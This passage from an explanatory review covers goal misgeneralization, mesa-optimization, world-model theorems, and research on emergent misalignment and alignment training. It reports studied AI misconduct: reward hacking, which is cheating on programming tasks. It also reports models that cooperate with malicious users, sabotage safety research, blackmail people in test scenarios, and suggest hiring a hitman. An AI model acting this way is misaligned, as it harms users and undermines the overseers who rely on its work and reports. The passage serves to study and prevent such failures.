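Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared these methods in three small grid worlds modelled on the earlier games. They varied α from 0.00001 to 0.1 and tested the agents mostly on distinguishing levels. For ordinary training, they used domain randomization, which draws new levels at random from a fixed mixture. The last column gives the approximate share of distinguishing levels that domain randomization needed to avoid goal misgeneralization.

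| World | Intended goal | Proxy goal | Distinguishing levels | Share needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the corner | Cheese placed anywhere | 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | Cheese and dish placed separately | 1% |
| Keys and chests | Open chests | Collect keys as well | 10 keys and 3 chests, instead of 3 and 10 | 10% |

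At lower shares, the agents still did well in ordinary levels but pursued the proxy in the others. So the 2% that helped so much in CoinRun is not a general threshold.

The researchers tested two regret-based methods. One stores levels with high estimated regret and trains the agent on them repeatedly. The other, called ACCEL, also edits the stored levels to make similar ones. In the main experiments, its edits could move walls or the mouse's starting point but could not turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one, so they could produce more of these rare levels only from ones already stored.

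Both methods usually raised the share of distinguishing levels well above α. In the corner world, they prevented goal misgeneralization at α = 1%, where domain randomization failed, and some versions worked at lower values of α. When the researchers calculated regret exactly, ACCEL performed well in all three worlds at every α above zero. However, maps of performance by cheese position showed that, with some methods, the mouse still did badly when the cheese was in certain places.

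Training longer with domain randomization only partly substituted for using regret-based methods. In the dish world with α = 0.001, domain randomization gradually stopped producing goal misgeneralization when training continued past 200 million steps. At lower values of α, even 1.5 billion steps reduced misgeneralization less than most regret-based methods did within 200 million. The regret-based methods took nearly twice as much computing time for the same number of training steps, because estimating regret also required playing levels.

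### When the regret estimate is wrong

Calculating exact regret requires knowing the best possible reward in each level. The researchers could calculate this reward in these small worlds, but doing so is usually impossible. A more practical method estimates it as the highest reward the agent has earned in the level. If the agent has never played the level well, this estimate is too low.

Suppose the best possible reward in a distinguishing level is 3, the agent now averages 1, and its best attempt earned 1.2. The true regret is 2, but the estimate is 0.2. An ordinary level with an estimated regret of 0.5 would then take priority, and the agent would get less practice where it needs it most. Something similar seems to have happened with keys and chests, where ACCEL with the practical estimate did worse than domain randomization. Chests are scarce in that world's distinguishing levels, so an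 agent that concentrates on keys is unlikely to earn a high reward by chance.

### Levels that nobody thinks to generate

The main versions of the regret-based methods also failed when the original mixture had no distinguishing levels, because they had nothing to amplify. A version of ACCEL that could also move the cheese, or change the numbers of keys and chests, succeeded without any such levels in the mixture, but its designers had to decide that these features could change.

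Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore assume that developers can generate distinguishing levels, even if they don't know which ones those are. This is easy when the goal is a coin in a video game. But Shah and colleagues point out that many features of the world, such as the absence of a pandemic, stay fixed throughout training, and developers can't easily anticipate all those that matter. Developers could instead train several systems that fit the data equally well and ask a person whenever the systems disagree, but having to stop at every disagreement could make the combined system too cautious.

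The theorems also assume that the reward is correct on distinguishing levels. Such levels are often unusual situations, where a reward designed for ordinary cases is most likely to be wrong. Regret-based methods could then do worse than random sampling, because they would train the agent more often on the levels with the faulty reward.

### Which features become goals

How noticeable the proxy is also matters. In the dish world, the agent's view was a stack of grids, one marking the cheese and six identical ones marking the dish. The researchers repeated the dish grid to encourage the agent to follow the proxy. When they used one grid for each object, all the methods were fairly robust even at small values of α. Extra dish grids made domain randomization much more prone to goal misgeneralization but had little effect on the regret-based methods. The 1% threshold for domain randomization therefore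 depended partly on how many grids marked the dish.

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) studied which features of a goal agents come to pursue. They trained agents to reach an object, such as a red cross, in a maze that changed every episode. Of the 108 agents in the main analysis, 12 learned one goal each, covering every combination of three colours and four shapes, and the other 96 learned one goal and then another. The researchers then put each agent in mazes containing two objects and recorded which one it reached first. They tested all 276 pairs of 24 objects, some of which had colours or shapes absent from training.

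Nothing in training determined how an agent should choose between two unfamiliar objects, but the choices were fairly consistent. For each agent, Brown and Young gave every object a score like a chess rating. An object rated 200 points above another should be chosen 76% of the time, and one rated 400 points above, 91%. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs predicted the preferred object in about 90% of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties. The 90% figure covers all 298 agents in the study, including 190 outside the main analysis.

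Shape usually influenced the agents more than colour, and the cross was the most influential shape. An agent trained on a red cross mainly sought crosses, while one trained on a red diamond mainly sought red objects. Black, the colour of the maze walls, had the least influence. But colour mattered more than shape in an experiment by Langosco and colleagues, where an agent trained to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time.

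### The order of goals

Agents often kept their early goals after later training. An agent trained on blue diamonds and then on red crosses still strongly favoured blue objects and diamonds. The mazes in the second stage contained no blue diamonds, so the agent lost no reward by still favouring them. Agents whose training goals covered more colours and shapes also pursued more of the test objects. In this experiment, training on more varied goals gave agents broader preferences rather than a single more general goal.

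When two successive goals shared a feature, training on the second goal strengthened the agent's preference for that feature and weakened its learning of the new one. An agent trained on red diamonds and then on red crosses valued red more than before, but valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on red crosses did. The likely cause is similar to gradient starvation, since the agent could already find red crosses by going to red objects.

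Brown and Young describe these effects with a simple model. An object's value is the sum of its features' values, and training on a goal changes these values until the object reaches a target value. If all features start at 0 and are equally easy to learn, and the target is 1, training on red diamonds gives red and diamond 0.5 each. A red cross is then already worth 0.5, so training on red crosses in the second stage divides the remaining 0.5 equally between red and cross. The table compares this order with the reverse and with training on both goals together.

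| Training | Red | Diamond | Cross | Red diamond | Red cross |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red diamond, then red cross | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 1.25 | 1.00 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.25 |
| Both goals mixed | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

All three agents trained on the same two goals but would make different choices. In this simplified version, an agent trained on red crosses last would even prefer a red diamond to a red cross. If the goals shared no feature, the training order would make no difference, and Brown and Young found no strong order effects in such cases.

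The order of goals therefore matters as well as their variety, but less than which goals the agent learned. The full model had an average prediction error of 0.151, compared with 0.153 for a version that ignored order, 0.204 for one that considered only the last goal, and 0.368 for assuming that all outcomes were equally likely. Including order helped more when the researchers fitted the model to agents with one goal and used it to predict those with two. The error was then 0.185 with order and 0.202 without it.

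The experiment used one type of network and one training algorithm. Each sequence of goals had at most two stages and was run only once. In the simple model, alternating between the two goals many times would gradually give the same values as mixing them. Brown and Young didn't train agents on repeated cycles, so it is unknown whether alternation would remove the first goal's influence in practice.

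## Does varied training favour systems that plan, and toward which goals?

Brown and Young recorded which objects their maze agents reached, but not how the agents chose their moves. An agent can respond to what it sees out of learned habit, or it can compare plans and choose the one that scores highest on some objective. An agent that plans can find new ways to pursue its objective in unfamiliar situations, even if its designers intended a different one.

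Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, argue that training on varied tasks favours systems that plan. They call a system an optimizer if it searches through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective represented inside it. The definition depends on how the system works, so a bottle cap is not an optimizer even though it keeps water in a bottle, because its designer did all the searching. If training produces a network that is itself an optimizer, they call the network a mesa-optimizer and its objective the mesa-objective.

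### A fixed budget of selection

Hubinger and colleagues start from the premise that good performance requires a minimum amount of selection among possible policies, which they measure in bits. Each bit halves the number of remaining candidates, so ten bits pick out one policy in 1,024. Training can do the selecting itself by tuning separate behaviours for each task, or it can build a search procedure into the network that selects actions for whatever task the network is given.

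Training can supply only a limited amount of selection, P. If N tasks each require a completely different policy, tuning has to divide this budget among them. A search procedure that supplies x bits takes f(x) bits to build, but training has to build it only once, because the same procedure works on every task. The number of bits each task receives is then

(P − f(x)) / N + x

Hubinger and colleagues assume that training settles on the x that maximises this total. In the invented example below, P is 10,000, and a search procedure that supplies 20 bits takes 4,000 bits to build.

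| Number of tasks N | Bits per task, tuning only | Bits per task, with search |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 620 |
| 100 | 100 | 80 |
| 200 | 50 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 26 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 20.6 |

With few tasks, building the search procedure takes too much of the budget away from tuning. The two approaches break even at 200 tasks (4,000/20). A larger budget would not change this number, because it would add the same amount to both approaches.

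The break-even rule for plasticity has a similar form. More tasks reduce the value of tuning but not of search, just as a more even mix of environments hurts only the fixed organism. However, f(x) is an acquisition penalty that applies once, like the extra description length of a general rule.

Hubinger and colleagues also argue that a preference for simple solutions favours search, sometimes even when the tasks do not vary. A list of the turns through one very long maze may need a longer description than a procedure that can solve any maze. Training that favours short descriptions strongly enough could then produce the general procedure from a single maze.

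### Objections to the argument

Search takes computation every time the network acts. Supplying 20 bits by checking every candidate would take about a million comparisons, and 30 bits would take about a billion. Hubinger and colleagues therefore expect a penalty on computing time to favour rules worked out in advance. Memory makes search easier because the network can spread it over many steps. Language models that write out their reasoning have a similar advantage.

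Gradient descent may also fail to find a search procedure that would perform well, because a half-built one may be no help at all.

The formula assumes that no two tasks share a policy, but each heuristic that Nikankin and colleagues found in language models covered many arithmetic problems. If each policy covered 50 tasks, 10,000 tasks would need only 200 policies, and the break-even point in the example would rise from 200 tasks to 10,000.

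A network can also generalize without comparing plans. Some of the transformers that Gibson and colleagues studied could predict unfamiliar Markov chains by counting transitions. Diverse training may therefore produce a general algorithm that isn't a planner. It is hard to check whether a network has learned to plan because there is no precise general definition of an optimizer, as Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge.

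Even if training produces a planner, the formula doesn't determine the planner's goal. In the CoinRun training levels, for instance, searching for routes to the coin would have supplied as many useful bits as searching for routes to the end of the level.

### What a competent agent must know

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, studied agents that make one decision after a known change to their environment. They proved that if an agent's decisions are nearly optimal across a large enough set of changes, its policy contains an approximate causal model. Such a model specifies which variables affect which others, and with what probabilities.

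Their proof recovers the model from the points at which the agent's decision switches. Suppose a doctor has to decide whether to treat a patient without examining them. Compared with doing nothing, treatment is worth 4 if the patient has the disease and −2 if not. Event A always causes the disease, while an outside observer doesn't know how event B affects it. One of the two has happened, and the doctor knows only the probability that it was A. If the doctor starts treating patients once this probability passes 20%, the expected value of treatment must be zero at that point:

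0.2 · 4 + 0.8 · (value of treatment after B) = 0

Treatment after B is therefore worth −1 on average, which means the patient has a 1/6 probability of having the disease. Repeating this with changes to every relevant variable reveals the full causal model. If the agent makes small errors, the recovered model will have roughly proportional errors and may miss weak causal links.

This theorem assumes that a system makes good decisions after changes to every relevant variable, and it covers only decisions that don't affect the environment. According to *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026), Ceriscioli and Mohan have extended the result to some sequences of decisions.

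Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, varied the goal instead of the environment. Their agents receive goals made up of as many as n steps, such as reaching one place and then another. The agent's chance of achieving each goal must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Its policy then reveals the probability P that an action leads from one state to another, with an error of at most

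√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

If P is 0.3 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most 0.068 for goals of up to 101 steps and 0.0068 for goals of up to 10,001 steps. An agent that plans further ahead must therefore encode a more accurate model.

In the proof, the agent chooses between two bets. Suppose an action opens a door 30% of the time, and the agent will try it 100 times. The agent can bet that the door will open at most k times or that it will open more than k times. A perfect agent bets on "more than k" when k is 29 and on "at most k" when k is 30, so we can infer from the switch that the probability is about 0.3. Estimating each probability takes only n goals of this kind, where n is the number of tries. The agent therefore has to handle long goals, but not every possible goal.

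Agents whose goals depend only on the result of their next action are an exception. Richens and colleagues proved that such an agent's policy can be optimal without revealing anything about these probabilities.

They also tested the method in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's assumption, but the recovered probabilities were still fairly accurate on average. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) proves a version that requires only good average performance. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random or can't observe their whole environment.

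These theorems are about what an agent knows and don't determine which goals it pursues. Richens and Everitt assume a known objective, and in the later theorem the goal is an input to the agent. They also proved that an accurate causal model is enough to find good policies for any objective that depends on the same variables. For example, the knowledge a doctor uses to choose the best treatment could equally be used to poison the patient.

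Richens and colleagues note that their theorems prove a world model exists in the agent's policy, not that the agent uses it to plan. The theorems also don't guarantee that varied training will produce an agent competent enough for them to apply. Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer that predicted orbits almost perfectly without showing signs of having learned Newton's law, but its training never required it to handle changes in how gravity works.

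### When the general solution is harmful

Training on a narrow task can also change a language model's behaviour on unrelated tasks. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which each answer contained a security flaw, without a warning to the user. The model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on similar tasks. It also gave misaligned answers to 20% of selected questions unrelated to code, compared with 0% before the training. For example, when a user was fed up with their husband, it suggested hiring a hitman. The rate of misaligned answers was about 50% for GPT-4.1. The researchers call this effect emergent misalignment.

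Training on secure code didn't have this effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for instance to teach a security class. Betley and colleagues therefore suspect that the apparent intention behind the answers matters, not just their content.

The original data fit both a narrow rule, "put security flaws in code", and a broad one, "act against the user's interests". The data contained no counterexamples to the broad rule, such as harmless answers to ordinary questions. When the user asks for insecure code, the data also fit the rule "do what the user asks", which is much closer to the model's earlier behaviour.

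The effect depends on the model and on how researchers test it. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that training on insecure code reduced alignment in GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Qwen3 and Qwen3.5. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports that it increased misalignment in GPT-4o on all six of its tests, but cites another study that found no effect in Qwen3-32B. Betley and colleagues found more misaligned answers when they asked for answers formatted as code, including in models that had seemed unaffected. In *Emergent Misalignment*, models that learned to write insecure code only after a trigger became misaligned only when that trigger was present. The broad rule can therefore depend on a cue, much like a plastic trait.

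Training may favour the broad rule because the narrow one needs an extra condition. A model that follows the narrow rule has to recognize when it is writing code and behave normally otherwise. If the fine-tuning data contain only code, that condition doesn't reduce the training loss.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, looked for a narrower solution by trying 29 learning-rate schedules on one model and one kind of data. None produced better general alignment with a similar or lower training loss. This fits the idea that the broad solution is easier to reach, but 29 schedules on one model can't rule out an equally good narrow solution.

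Reward hacking, in which a system earns rewards in an unintended way, can also generalize to other kinds of misbehaviour. In 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on real tasks where cheating worked. The model learned to cheat, and in other tests it cooperated with malicious users and tried to sabotage safety research. Safety training on ordinary conversations made it behave well in conversation, but it still misbehaved when it worked as an agent.

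More diverse safety training reduced this problem, and so did telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable. With that instruction, the model still learned to cheat but showed much less misalignment elsewhere. The instruction made cheating compatible with doing what the user wanted, and the request for insecure code played the same role in Betley and colleagues' experiments.

A general solution is desirable only if the rule that generalizes is the intended one. In modular addition, any rule that correctly fills in the whole table will do. If training data contain insecure code or rewards for cheating, developers would want the effect on the model to stay as narrow as possible. But if a model learns to be honest in medical conversations, they want it to be honest everywhere.

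### Narrow and broad alignment training

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compares narrow and broad ways of preventing misconduct in Anthropic's Claude models. The tests placed a model in fictional situations where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. The table shows how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved after different kinds of further training.

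| Further training | Amount of text, tokens | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Declining to misbehave in similar situations | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with more ethical reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advising users who face dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

In the advice conversations, the user faced the dilemma and the model only advised them. These conversations resembled the test much less than the other examples did, but they were as effective as 28 times as much text about situations like those in the test. The resulting model also did better on a broader alignment assessment.

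The content of the answers mattered at least as much as the unfamiliar setting. To write the advice, Claude drafted each answer, then revised it to fit Anthropic's written principles for the model. Without the revision, the misalignment rate was 19%, close to the original 22%. The experiment therefore doesn't isolate the effect of breadth.

In another experiment from the same study, Kutasov and colleagues varied breadth more directly. They used reinforcement learning on conversations in which users made harmful requests, and added tool descriptions and more varied instructions to some of them without changing the user's request. The tools were never useful in these conversations, but with these additions alignment improved slightly faster on the tests, in which the model did use tools. The researchers don't claim that these methods would prevent reward hacking in training that encourages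 it.

*Broadening the training set for alignment* distinguishes such changes in irrelevant details from adding edge cases, which show how a rule applies in unusual situations. Unused tools are irrelevant details, and varying them can teach a model that its principles apply whether or not tools are available. But teaching the model which of two principles to follow when they conflict requires edge cases, which can serve as counterexamples to an unintended rule.

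Broad improvement doesn't always require training in many subject areas. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI replaced 5% of a model's usual reinforcement learning data with conversations that rewarded good behaviour. The conversations covered 15 traits, such as truthfulness and openness to correction, in 12 subject areas. The resulting model outscored a normally trained one on 44 of 53 other evaluations, and averaged 9.1 percentage points higher across all 53.

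They then trained another model on conversations about health only, and it improved on 17 of 19 evaluations unrelated to health. For example, its score for not cheating on impossible programming tasks rose from 14% to 40%. This is the reverse of emergent misalignment, since good behaviour in one area spread to others. But the study doesn't show how much the number of subject areas matters, because they used different sets of evaluations to compare each of the two models with ordinary training.

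Varied situations were not enough without a reward for the intended behaviour. When Jagadeesh and colleagues used the varied conversations from all 12 areas but rewarded only general helpfulness, they found no significant improvement on ten representative evaluations.

### Where alignment training stops working

Some alignment training generalizes poorly. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* trained models on 230,000 documents about fictional AI systems. One model's documents described systems that behaved well, another's described systems that behaved badly, and a third model received no such documents. All three were then trained on mathematics, programming and other reasoning tasks, without any safety training. On questions similar to the documents, the models differed as expected. In more realistic conversations, the difference between the models trained on good and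 bad examples mostly disappeared, and on tasks where the models acted as agents, all three did about equally well on average.

Kutasov and colleagues had more success with documents. Stories about well-behaved AI systems, together with documents about Claude's principles, reduced blackmail in their test from 65% to 19%. The two studies used different documents, models and later training, so we can't tell which difference mattered. One possible reason is that Anthropic's documents explained the principles behind good behaviour more fully, while OpenAI's mostly described choices in particular scenarios.

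Earlier training can also determine which general rule a model learns from the same examples. In another experiment, Anthropic trained two models on documents describing different values, then fine-tuned both on identical examples of cheese preferences. Each model applied the values from its own documents to new subjects, such as art and transport. The cheese examples fit both sets of values, so more of them would not have shown which set was intended.

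Later training on good behaviour can leave a harmful rule in place for certain situations. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes a version of GPT-4o trained on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers. The model gave almost no misaligned answers in the standard test, but it still gave a substantial number on two of the eight questions when its instructions resembled those for a coding task. The good examples contradicted the rule "act against the user's interests", but probably not the rule "do so when the task looks like coding". Good answers in coding tasks would have contradicted both.

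Varied training data also gives mixed results for guard models, which check other models' behaviour. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) reports that more diverse training data reliably helped these models detect unfamiliar cases of scheming. For other kinds of failure, it made little difference or made detection worse.

*Alignment via Generalization* (2026) proposes a mathematical framework for working out how much variety is enough. It treats the intended objective as a family of proxies, each with its own examples, measure of error and acceptable level of error. Training is varied enough when a system trained on some of the proxies also does well on the rest. The number of proxies this requires depends on how the family represents the intended objective, and on what connects the proxies used in training to the others. For instance,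 if every proxy in training rewards good behaviour in conversation, any guarantee about the system's behaviour as an agent has to assume a connection between conversational and agentic behaviour.
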